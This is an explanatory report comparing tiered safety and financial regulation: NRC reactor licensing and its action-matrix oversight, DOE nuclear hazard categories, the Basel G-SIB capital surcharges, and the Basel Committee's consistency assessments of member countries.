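A company can get a power reactor licensed in two steps or one. In the two-step process, it gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design and applies for an operating licence later. This lets it start building sooner, but it risks finishing a plant that the NRC will not let it run. A combined licence covers both construction and operation, so the company has to settle nearly all of the design first. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC must confirm that the finished plant meets criteria written into the licence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the NRC tailored both processes largely to big reactors cooled by ordinary water.

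### The Department of Energy's hazard categories

The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) defines three categories and a class below them by how far serious harm could reach. The table's last column comes from guidance that FindLaw reproduces.

| Category | Reach of serious harm | Typical contents | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beyond the site | Reactors of 20 megawatts or more | Full, in a format developed for commercial power plants |
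| 2 | Across the site | Smaller reactors; enough material to give someone 1 rem at just under 300 metres; material that could start an accidental chain reaction | Full |
| 3 | Close to the release | Enough material to give someone 10 rem at 30 metres | Simplified and largely qualitative |
| Below 3 | Less than category 3 | Smaller amounts | None under these rules |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and US radiation workers may normally receive up to 5 rem a year. The department has converted the doses in the table into a threshold quantity for each radioactive substance. A facility with several substances divides the amount of each by its threshold and adds up the results:

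sum of ratios = Σ (amount held ÷ threshold quantity)

If the sum is 1 or more, the facility belongs in that category or a higher one.

Suppose a laboratory holds 20 g of plutonium-239 and 0.5 g of americium-241. The category 3 thresholds are 38.2 g and 0.835 g. Dividing each quantity by its threshold and adding the results gives 20 ÷ 38.2 + 0.5 ÷ 0.835 = 1.12. The category 2 thresholds are 1,090 g and 24.6 g, which give a sum of 0.04. There is also far too little plutonium for a chain reaction, so the laboratory is in category 3. Its operator must describe the facility and its work, analyse the hazards qualitatively, and justify the controls, which are mainly inventory limits and safety programmes. The department reviews the analysis and can add conditions.

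If the laboratory permanently gave up just 0.2 g of americium, its sum would fall to 0.88 and the laboratory would no longer need the safety analysis, though the department's quality assurance rules would still apply. The standard counts the largest inventory the facility will hold, so removing material temporarily before an inspection would not lower the sum. Operators can leave out of the sum any material in certified shipping containers or in sealed sources that have passed specified tests. They can also count two buildings separately if, among other conditions, the buildings share no ventilation and a fire in one cannot make the other fail.

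The thresholds assume that a certain share of the material would escape in an accident. An operator who can show that less would escape may use a higher threshold:

new threshold = old threshold × (assumed share ÷ justified share)

The standard's starting threshold for phosphorus-32 is about 12 curies (a unit of radioactivity), which assumes that half the material would escape. If the material is in a form that would release only 1 percent, the threshold could rise to 12 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 600 curies. A facility's hazard category can therefore depend as much on the accident analysis as on how much material it holds.

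### A disputed threshold at Los Alamos

A revised calculation more than quadrupled the amount of plutonium that a building at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory could hold without entering category 3. The limit was 8.4 g when the building received its first radioactive material in 2014. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Changes for Analytical Chemistry and Materials Characterization* explains that the limit later rose to 38.6 g because of better knowledge of radiation doses and of how material escapes in accidents. It says 38.6 g under the new calculation carries the same health risk as 8.4 g under the old one.

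The department then proposed moving the building into category 3, with a limit of 400 g. The project lasted almost a decade and involved hundreds of staff (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2023). Exchange Monitor reported that the contractor found seven problems in its own readiness review, that it had to fix four of them before starting work in the new category, and that the government planned a separate review.

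The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department, disputed the revised thresholds. Its *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021) found that the original category 3 method had limited the dose to individual organs as well as to the whole body. The newer methods dropped the organ limits, even though the dose to bone is the stricter constraint for plutonium. The threshold therefore rose partly because the test was weaker, not only because the science had improved.

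The board also objected that contractors could choose among three documents with different thresholds. Under a directive from NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, the category 2 threshold for plutonium-239 was 2.4 times as high as in the 2018 standard. The difference did not affect the Los Alamos building, since 400 g is below both thresholds. But a building with 2,000 g of plutonium-239, in a form that could not start a chain reaction, would be in category 2 under the standard and category 3 under the directive.

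Commenters on a 2020 Department of Energy rule feared that the department could change its method without consulting the public. The department answered in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) that it intended to make future changes through formal rulemaking.

### Resident inspectors and the action matrix

A licence class or hazard category shows how much harm a facility could do, but not how well its staff maintain it. At power plants, the NRC checks this partly through resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time. Specialists from its regional offices carry out further inspections. The NRC began posting resident inspectors in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It periodically moves them to new sites so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The programme has inspired proposals to embed examiners at AI companies.

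Plant owners also report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC validates them. Indicators and inspection findings both receive a colour. According to POWER Magazine, a green finding has very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. For many findings, the NRC calculates how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

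| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The colours determine the reactor's place in a table called the action matrix. The NRC's *Action Matrix* has five columns:

| Column | Who leads the response | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
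| 1. Licensee response | Plant owner | Routine inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | NRC regional office | An added inspection of the problem and its cause |
| 3. Degraded performance | NRC regional office | A broader added inspection |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | NRC senior management | An extensive inspection of the whole plant, and possibly formal orders |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | NRC senior management | Shutdown |

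A "cornerstone" is an area of safety, such as preventing events that could start an accident. Under NRC rules archived in 2012, two white results or one yellow made a cornerstone "degraded". If it stayed degraded for five quarters in a row and had at least two separate problems in that time, the NRC treated it as a repeated failure.

The NRC rates each reactor separately, even when two share a site. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, one white indicator from 2016 put unit 2 in column 2, while unit 1 stayed in column 1, according to a 2017 version of the NRC's *Action Matrix*.

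This system replaced one that rated plants only about every two years and put the worst on a watch list. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* says the watch list led to little besides observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on it for nearly eight of the old system's last ten years. Under the matrix, a worse rating automatically brings more inspection.

### Does the matrix predict or improve safety?

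The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from individual cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, reviewed the system's first decade. It praised the handling of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where indicators and inspections detected a decline in performance. All three reactors there spent more than four years outside column 1. But it also found that the NRC took too long to restore the performance of reactors in the poorer columns.

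The system missed one of the most serious safety problems of that decade. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and the agency's indicators could not detect corrosion that nobody had looked for.

A statistical test is difficult because severe accidents are rare. The US fleet has more than 4,000 reactor-years of experience, according to POWER Magazine. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, that would produce an average of about 0.4 accidents, too few to compare columns. Researchers could study unplanned shutdowns instead, but these are among the indicators the NRC uses to assign a reactor to a column. Reactors also often improve after an unusually bad year without any help,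 which makes extra inspections look more effective than they are. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), compiled by the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum, tracks reactors' columns by quarter from 2000 to 2023. Such data can show how long reactors take to recover in the NRC's ratings, but not whether they became safer.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants. The order also calls for simpler hearings, a smaller advisory committee and less burdensome oversight of operating reactors.

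Its main argument is that the NRC guards against remote risks without weighing the downsides of having less nuclear power. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. This comparison exaggerates the effect of licensing. The NRC has also issued combined licences for about a dozen reactors that companies never finished, and in most cases never started, largely because of cost and weak demand.

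Critics worry most about the NRC's independence. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the order would compromise that independence and make a serious accident more likely. Weeks later, Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners. The deadlines add to the pressure, since the NRC may pause them only if the applicant is at fault. If staff have not resolved a difficult safety question after 18 months, the NRC must approve the reactor anyway, refuse it or miss the deadline.

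Congress called for a separate reform, known as Part 53, in 2019, and the NRC finished it in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 is a third, optional way to license a reactor. Designers of reactors cooled by gas or molten salt previously needed many exemptions from rules written for water-cooled plants. Now they can use risk analysis to work out which safety and security measures their design needs. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think application costs could fall by half, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

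Like the WHO's move away from fixed biosafety levels, Part 53 makes compliance harder for inspectors to judge. New designs also have little operating history to test the analysis against. The rule took effect only on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, so there is no record yet of how plants licensed under it perform.

The NRC has also started to sort its own procedures into tiers. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes three hearing tracks based on the complexity of the application. Most hearings should take about a year and the simplest about six months, whereas they often used to take several years. Hearings will also run alongside the staff's technical review rather than after it.

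In November the NRC narrowed its advisory committee's work to new designs and important safety issues, a change the committee's chairman supported (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This saves experts from repeating routine reviews, but someone has to decide which designs are routine before the committee examines them.

The order gave the NRC until November 23, 2026 to finish revising its rules. In September the NRC was still proposing changes to licensing and oversight that would apply to both existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Cuts to routine inspection could save effort at well-run plants, but they could also distort the action matrix, because inspectors who spend less time at a plant will probably find fewer problems. The plant could then stay in column 1 even as its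 performance declines.

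## Surcharge buckets for systemically important banks

The score that sets large banks' capital surcharges measures only how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how well its managers run it. The NRC, by contrast, moves a reactor to a stricter oversight column when its owner runs it badly.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international banking standards, designed the system after the financial crisis that began in 2007. Governments had rescued large banks at great expense because they feared the effects of their collapse. A bank that scores high enough is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, publishes the list every November.

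### How the score works

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* divides the score equally among five categories and uses 13 indicators.

| Category (20 percent each) | Indicators, with their share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, roughly the bank's assets plus commitments such as unused credit lines (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims outside the home country (10%); liabilities outside it (10%) |
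| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial institutions; debts to them; securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets held in safekeeping for clients; payments (6.67% each); underwriting of shares and bonds; trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; "Level 3" assets, which have no reliable market price; certain securities that the bank may sell (6.67% each) |

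For each indicator, the bank's amount is divided by the total for a worldwide sample:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, plus the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that supervisors add. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's exposures scores 300 for size. The indicators combine into five category scores, and the bank's final score is their average, rounded to a whole number.

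An older version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, which had 12 indicators, calculates the score of a hypothetical bank. The bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in exposures, so it scores 250 for size. It scores 208.3 for interconnectedness, 391.7 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. Because it holds a fifth of all client assets in safekeeping, its substitutability score is 836.7, but the rules cap this category at 500. The average of the five category scores is 282.5, which rounds to 283. Without the cap, the bank would score 350 and need a larger surcharge.

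A bank's final score determines its bucket. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sets the surcharges below, as percentages of risk-weighted assets. The bank counts come from Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) and the names from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the November 2026 list |
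|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG), Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

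The 29 banks are the same as in 2025, and only two changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2, and MUFG moved down from it.

Supervisors can override the score only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the surcharge than to raise it, and the reverse holds for a foreign supervisor. This makes it harder for governments to favour their own banks or burden their rivals'.

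### From 329 to 331 points

If a bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets moves from 329 points to 331, its surcharge rises from 1.5 to 2.0 percent, or from €15 billion to €20 billion.

The bank must raise the extra €5 billion from shareholders instead of borrowing it, but it keeps the money and uses it to fund its business. If shareholders expect a return of 10 percent and lenders 4 percent, the difference costs the bank about €300 million a year before tax. The true cost is probably lower, because more capital makes the bank safer and its investors should therefore accept a somewhat lower return.

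Some activities raise the score much faster than others. The table estimates how much of any one activity a bank would have to add to raise its score by two points. The estimates use the worldwide totals for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* and ignore the small effect of the bank's own growth on those totals.

| Activity | Worldwide total | Increase that adds two points |
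|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | €112 trillion | €112 billion |
| Cross-border claims | €26.5 trillion | €53 billion |
| Client assets in safekeeping | €228 trillion | €684 billion |
| Level 3 assets | €756 billion | €2.3 billion |

Level 3 assets are scarce, so a modest purchase noticeably changes a bank's share of the total. This may help explain why complexity, the category that includes them, contributed most to score changes in both 2025 and 2026. It also means a bank just above a threshold can often get below it without becoming much smaller.

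According to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a higher surcharge applies from the January fourteen months after the list appears. BNP Paribas's increase, which is based mainly on data from the end of 2025, should therefore apply from January 2028. A lower surcharge applies immediately unless national authorities delay it. If a G-SIB falls short of its surcharge, the limits on its dividends last until it completes an agreed plan to rebuild its capital.

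### How the Committee chose the thresholds

The Committee settled the surcharges in 2011, before it had fixed the scores that would separate the buckets. It started from the idea that a G-SIB's failure should be no more costly, on average, than that of the largest bank outside the group:

probability of failure × damage = the same for both banks

If a G-SIB's failure would do four times as much damage as another bank's, for example, the G-SIB should be a quarter as likely to fail. The Basel Committee estimated how much extra capital would achieve this. Its *Global systemically important banks* (2011) gives a range of about 1 to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, with most estimates between 2 and 4 percent. The Committee chose 1 to 2.5 percent for the occupied buckets, citing uncertainty about how to measure systemic risk.

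Many banks replied that the surcharges lacked empirical justification. The Committee cited a macroeconomic study, which estimated that each percentage point of extra capital at G-SIBs would slow annual growth by 0.007 percentage points over eight years. Having fewer financial crises would be worth 0.4 to 0.5 percent of GDP a year. The estimated benefit is much larger than the cost but harder to verify, because it depends on how many crises the extra capital prevents.

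The score thresholds came later. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013) still marked the boundaries between buckets with letters from A to E. The Committee planned to replace these with numbers based on banks' end-2012 data, set so that the highest occupied bucket would have a surcharge of 2.5 percent. This produced the 130-point cut-off and the 100-point bands. The Committee called this policy judgement informed by empirical analysis. The thresholds reflect how the largest banks compared with one another in 2012, and there is no evidence that a bank's failure suddenly becomes more dangerous at 130 points.

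The Committee deliberately left the top bucket, bucket 5, empty. Its surcharge is one percentage point higher than bucket 4's, to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. If a bank enters bucket 5, the Committee will add a bucket 6 with a surcharge of 4.5 percent, so there will always be a penalty for growing further.

### Revisions in 2013 and 2018

The most important change in 2013 was to the worldwide totals, which now change every year. Banks had complained that under annual updates, a bank could shrink and still see no improvement in its score because other banks had shrunk too. The Committee had agreed in 2011 to hold the totals fixed for three years at a time. It reversed this decision because it could not adequately remove the effect of exchange rates, and because updating the totals every three years could cause sudden jumps in scores.

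The 2013 version also introduced the cap on substitutability. Three years of trial data had shown that this category had a greater effect than the Committee intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or safekeeping. The Committee said it would reconsider the cap at its first review.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2018) kept the basic structure. It added trading volume as the thirteenth indicator, halved the weight of underwriting to accommodate it, and extended several indicators to banks' insurance subsidiaries. These changes first affected the assessment based on end-2021 data. The Committee kept the cap but still hoped to remove it at the next review.

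Regulators also haven't settled what counts as cross-border. A French bank's loan to an Italian company counts, even though the euro area has a common banking supervisor, while a New York bank's loan to a California company does not. In May 2026 the Basel Committee agreed to consult on whether to write special treatment of exposures within the European banking union into the framework.

### The second US method

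US banks calculate their surcharge in two ways. Method 1, which determines whether a bank is a G-SIB, closely follows the Basel score but still uses 12 indicators. A bank that scores at least 130 must then calculate a method 2 score, which differs in two respects.

First, method 2 replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding. This is money borrowed for short periods, largely from other financial firms and big investors, who may refuse to renew their loans when they become nervous. Several large institutions ran into trouble this way in 2008. The Federal Reserve calculates this part of the score as:

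funding score = 350 × (weighted short-term funding ÷ risk-weighted assets)

A bank with $200 billion of such funding, after weighting, and $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets would get 70 points.

Second, method 2 multiplies the amount of each of the bank's other activities by a fixed coefficient, based on average worldwide totals for 2012 and 2013, instead of comparing it with current totals. If a bank halves its cross-border claims, the points it gets for them also halve, whatever its competitors do. The Federal Reserve chose this approach in 2015 so that banks could predict how their decisions would affect their surcharge.

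The drawback is that inflation and economic growth push scores up. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 1 score of the eight US G-SIBs fell by 3 percent, while their method 2 score rose by 18 percent. An 18 percent rise in a bank's method 2 score, from 600 to 708, would have raised its surcharge from 3.0 to 3.5 percent, even if the bank had grown only as fast as the economy. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal would lower the coefficients and then adjust them every year.

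A US bank must meet whichever surcharge is larger. Countries may exceed the Basel surcharge but not go below it, so this rule lets the Federal Reserve add a penalty for fragile funding while still meeting the international standard. In practice, method 2 usually produces the larger surcharge. For JPMorgan, it produced double the Basel surcharge of 2.5 percent, according to Migliorato (2025) in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring*. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that by December 2026 six US banks had higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method, and that the gap was the widest on record.

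Such differences are now part of a wider argument about competitiveness. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026) describes how national variations on the Basel rules have led people to think that some banks compete on unequal terms.

### Other duties of a G-SIB

Of the main international requirements, only capital rises from bucket to bucket. The others apply to every G-SIB regardless of bucket. A bank that crosses the 130-point cut-off therefore takes on much more than the 1.0 percent surcharge, although it gets time to meet the other requirements.

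- **Loss-absorbing debt.** A G-SIB must have enough capital and long-term debt to cover losses if it fails. Authorities can cancel this debt or convert it into shares, so that investors bear the losses before taxpayers do. The minimum has been 18 percent of risk-weighted assets since 2022 for most G-SIBs.
- **Resolution planning.** The bank and its regulators must plan how to wind it down or restructure it in a crisis. Senior regulators from the main countries where it operates meet in a crisis management group to review whether the plan would work.
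- **Closer supervision.** Supervisors expect better risk management, internal controls and data from G-SIBs than from other banks. The Federal Reserve has overseen the US G-SIBs through a dedicated national programme. The European Central Bank gives every large bank it supervises directly its own team, so in the euro area a dedicated team does not depend on G-SIB status.

The capital surcharge did not prevent Credit Suisse from failing in March 2023. The bank was a G-SIB in bucket 1 and met its capital requirements, but customers had lost confidence and were withdrawing money fast. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public support, and wiped out about 16 billion Swiss francs of bonds designed to absorb losses. The takeover left Switzerland with one even larger bank, and UBS moved from bucket 1 to bucket 2 later that year.

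### Have surcharges made banks less systemically important?

The Committee hoped that surcharges would make bank failures less likely and also encourage banks to reduce the damage their failure could do. The list of G-SIBs gives a mixed impression of whether banks have reduced that damage. There were 28 G-SIBs in November 2012 and 29 in 2026, but fewer are in bucket 4. In 2012 Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and JPMorgan were provisionally in that bucket. Only JPMorgan is there now, and Deutsche Bank has fallen to bucket 1.

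A bank's Basel score can fall even as the bank grows, because the score is a share of a growing total. The sample's total exposures rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, partly because of changes to the sample and definitions. A bank with 3 percent of the total would have scored 300 for size in both years while growing from €2.0 trillion to €3.4 trillion. The growth of Chinese banks also reduces other banks' shares. In 2025, ICBC became the first Chinese bank to move up to bucket 3.

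The Basel Committee's data show that the sample's total exposures rose by 69 percent over those 11 years, while the face value of its privately traded derivatives rose by only 12 percent and its Level 3 assets by 27 percent. By these measures, large banks became less complex for their size. The surcharge rewards lower complexity, but the totals also include banks that are not G-SIBs and are not subject to it.

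The eight US G-SIBs show little sign of having shrunk overall. Their method 1 scores have been fairly stable because, as the Federal Reserve explains, their activities have historically grown at about the same rate as the worldwide totals. Since 2020 their combined assets have also grown faster than the trend of the previous decade. That growth coincided with the pandemic and the government's response to it, so it does not show that the surcharges had no effect.

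None of these figures isolates the effect of the surcharge. Regulators introduced it alongside stricter limits on borrowing, new liquidity rules and a requirement for loss-absorbing debt, and some banks, including Deutsche Bank, were shrinking because of heavy losses. Year-end figures can also overstate the change because some banks cut back briefly around the reporting date. The figures are still consistent with the view that the surcharge and the other rules together restrained some G-SIBs.

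## Basel consistency assessments: enforcing standards without a treaty

The G-SIB surcharges bind a bank only once its own country has written them into its rules. The Basel Committee cannot make a country do so because it has no formal authority over governments, and its decisions "have no legal force", according to a Committee press release (2025). The IAEA cannot force its way into a closed site, but it does inspect under binding agreements. The Basel Committee relies instead on its members' commitment to adopt the standards they negotiated.

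In 2012 the Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to hold members to that commitment. Officials from some members examine the rules of others and publish a grade. Governments could review one another's AI regulators in the same way. The programme covers 28 jurisdictions that together hold 90 percent of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025).

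### What the Committee checks

The Basel Committee's *RCAP* describes checks on timeliness, consistency and outcomes. For timeliness, members report which standards they have adopted, and the Committee shows their progress on a colour-coded dashboard. For consistency, a team of experts compares a member's rules with the Basel text.

The outcome checks compare banks instead of rules. Large banks often use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, so two banks with the same loans can report different capital ratios. In 2013 the Committee found that differences in method could move some banks' ratios by as much as two percentage points from a 10 percent benchmark. It has put off further comparisons until members have fully implemented the latest rules on risk-weighted assets.

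### One assessment from start to finish

In October 2026 the Committee published its assessment of South Korea's leverage ratio, a rule that requires banks to have core capital of at least 3 percent of their total exposures, however safe those exposures seem. HuffPost Korea (2026) reported that the work began in late 2025 and also covered Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the UK. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the usual timetable:

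| Months before publication | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 to 12 | The Committee's staff prepare a self-assessment questionnaire for the member |
| 12 to 9 | The Committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, typically a senior official from a member authority |
| 9 to 6 | The leader and the member agree on the scope, the timetable and a sample of banks; the member returns its questionnaire |
| 6 to 3 | Assessors compare the rules, question the member's officials, and draft findings and grades |
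| 3 to 2.5 | The member comments on the draft and reaches the cut-off date for changing its rules |
| 2.5 to 1.5 | A separate review team of three or four people checks the draft |
| 1 to 0 | The Committee approves and publishes the report |

Two assessors cover each area. The first flags anything in the national rules that does not clearly match the Basel text, and the second removes differences that are only in wording. The team then estimates how much each remaining deviation matters, using data from banks that together normally hold at least 60 percent of the relevant banking assets.

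Suppose a country let banks leave 5 percent of their exposures out of the leverage ratio. A bank with €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of exposures would report 4 ÷ 95 = 4.2 percent instead of 4.0 percent. Assessors make this kind of calculation for the banks in the sample. They also consider whether a deviation that is harmless today could become important within about three years. When they lack usable numbers, they rely on expert judgement, which can lower a grade but not raise it.

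Members have a strong incentive to fix problems early, because the grade reflects any binding changes they make before the cut-off date. South Korea received the top grade after its financial supervisor amended its detailed rules during the assessment. A member that needs longer can ask for a delay, normally of up to three months.

The Committee approves reports by consensus. The assessed member can comment at the meeting but takes no part in the decision, and the published report includes the member's response. Later teams normally re-examine any serious deviations. A member that has since changed its rules can ask for a better grade without waiting for the next assessment.

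### The four grades

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition between banks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or very unlikely |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the member has not adopted the standard |

In October 2025, the Committee renamed the "materially non-compliant" grade "partially non-compliant" to make the order of the grades clearer. The new name does that, but it sounds mild for a grade that means a significant effect.

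Each component of a standard gets its own grade, and the overall grade should not normally be more than one step above the lowest component grade. Members may exceed Basel standards, but a strict rule in one area cannot make up for a weak one elsewhere. A member that has not published all its final rules by a set date is temporarily graded non-compliant by default. For the latest rules on risk-weighted assets, that date is January 1, 2028.

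### Results so far

The Committee has completed 19 assessments of each of four standards, counting the EU as one member. It assessed capital rules from 2012 to 2016 and short-term liquidity from 2014 to 2017. From 2018 to 2025 it assessed rules on stable funding and on large exposures to a single borrower. It has not assessed Russia since 2016, and it has assessed the UK separately since the UK left the EU.

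In the capital round, 15 members were compliant. Indonesia, South Korea and the United States were largely compliant, and the EU was materially non-compliant. The UK was the last member assessed in the 2018–2025 round and was largely compliant on both standards, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

These grades describe the rules after members have had a chance to correct them, so a top grade does not mean that a country's original rules were close to the standard. By December 2014 many assessed members had amended their rules in response to findings, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014). Each report lists the corrections the member made during the assessment, and these are better evidence of the programme's influence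 than the grade.

### The EU's capital assessment of 2014

The Committee graded 14 components of the EU's capital rules. Eight were compliant and four, including the definition of capital and the standard method for credit risk, were largely compliant, according to A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework*. The other two had more serious problems.

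The EU's rules for banks that model their own credit risk were materially non-compliant. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) attributes this mainly to the treatment of loans to small businesses, larger companies and governments. For example, the EU multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small businesses by 0.7619, so a €1 million loan that would normally need €80,000 of capital needed only about €61,000. Banks that modelled their other loans could also keep treating many governments' debt as risk-free.

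The EU's rules on derivatives were non-compliant. Basel standards require banks to hold capital against the risk that a derivative will lose value because the other party to the contract becomes less likely to pay, but the EU exempted contracts with governments, pension funds and many non-financial companies. Supporters of the exemption argued that banks would otherwise pass the cost on to businesses that use derivatives to protect themselves against, for instance, currency movements.

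The seven members with earlier full assessments had all been found compliant, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). The United States received its grade on the same day as the EU. Mondaq's *The Basel Committee issues report assessing the US implementation* lists seven of the 13 US components as compliant, four as largely compliant and two as materially non-compliant.

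The European Commission's reply, *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), welcomed the programme but stressed that the EU applied standards designed for large international banks to all of its 8,000 banks. This is a reasonable defence of easier terms for small local lenders, but it does not explain why the EU's largest international banks should have the same concessions.

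Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* argued that closer compliance was in the EU's own long-term interest. The Brussels think tank wanted the European Central Bank to act first and legislators to follow. But the central bank could not fix all the major problems itself, because that required changing the EU's main capital regulation, as the rating agency Fitch pointed out in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014).

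EU legislators mostly kept or widened their departures from the Basel standards. In 2019 they extended the small-business discount to larger loans, and in 2024 they kept both the discount and the derivatives exemption when they adopted the final Basel III standards. The Committee expects to publish its next assessment of the EU's risk-based capital rules in the second quarter of 2029, so the 2014 grade will probably stand for more than 14 years.

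### Assessments of the G-SIB rules

In June 2016 the Committee published separate assessments of the G-SIB rules in China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, which together were home to every G-SIB at the time. It found all five compliant, including the two that had done worst on capital in 2014. The G-SIB standard was probably easier to adopt faithfully because it applied to only about 30 banks and did not affect politically sensitive matters such as lending to small businesses.

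The current leverage ratio assessments cover another G-SIB requirement. On top of the 3 percent minimum, a G-SIB must hold additional core capital equal to half its surcharge percentage, applied to total exposures. A bank with a 2.5 percent surcharge therefore needs 4.25 percent in total (3 + 1.25). The Committee plans to publish the results for China, the EU and the United States in the second quarter of 2027.

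### Why members comply

Some of the pressure to comply comes from markets. Fitch considered EU compliance important for restoring investors' confidence in how banks measure risk. Foreign regulators also create pressure. An EU bank, for example, generally needs more capital against a loan to a foreign bank if the European Commission has not recognised the regulation in that bank's country as equivalent to the EU's.

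Reputation matters too. HuffPost Korea reported in a headline that South Korea had done better than the UK and Canada, and the country's supervisor promised to prepare just as carefully for the next assessment. Officials also know that the colleagues whose rules they assess may later assess their own country's rules.

The effect of these pressures is hard to isolate because members negotiated the standards and would have adopted many of them anyway, and no comparable group of countries adopted them without being assessed. South Korea's amendments suggest that assessments can at least correct details. Judging by the EU's record, assessments appear to have much less influence over a concession with strong political support, at least in a market too large for foreign banks and investors to avoid.

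A good grade is also little evidence of good supervision, because assessors do not examine how well supervisors enforce the rules or whether banks follow them. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank review supervision separately. Switzerland's capital, liquidity and G-SIB rules had all been graded compliant years before Credit Suisse failed in 2023. The failure does not show that the grades were wrong, but they were not a judgement on Swiss supervision.

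Banks have a different complaint. Writing for the American Bankers Association in *ABA Viewpoint*, Carney (2025) called on the Committee to recognise outcomes instead of just checking boxes. The association's members would benefit if regulators had more freedom to depart from the text. Still, assessors don't let strict rules offset weak ones, so a country can get a poor grade even if its banks hold plenty of capital overall.

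Assessors may also have conflicts of interest, because they come from countries whose banks compete with the assessed member's. They could grade harshly to burden a rival, or leniently in the hope of similar treatment later. The review team and the rule that assessors must be independent of the assessed member reduce these risks, but draft grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether anyone softened them. The EU's result is some evidence against mutual leniency, since nine of the Committee's 27 members at the time were EU countries.

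### Basel III at the end of 2026

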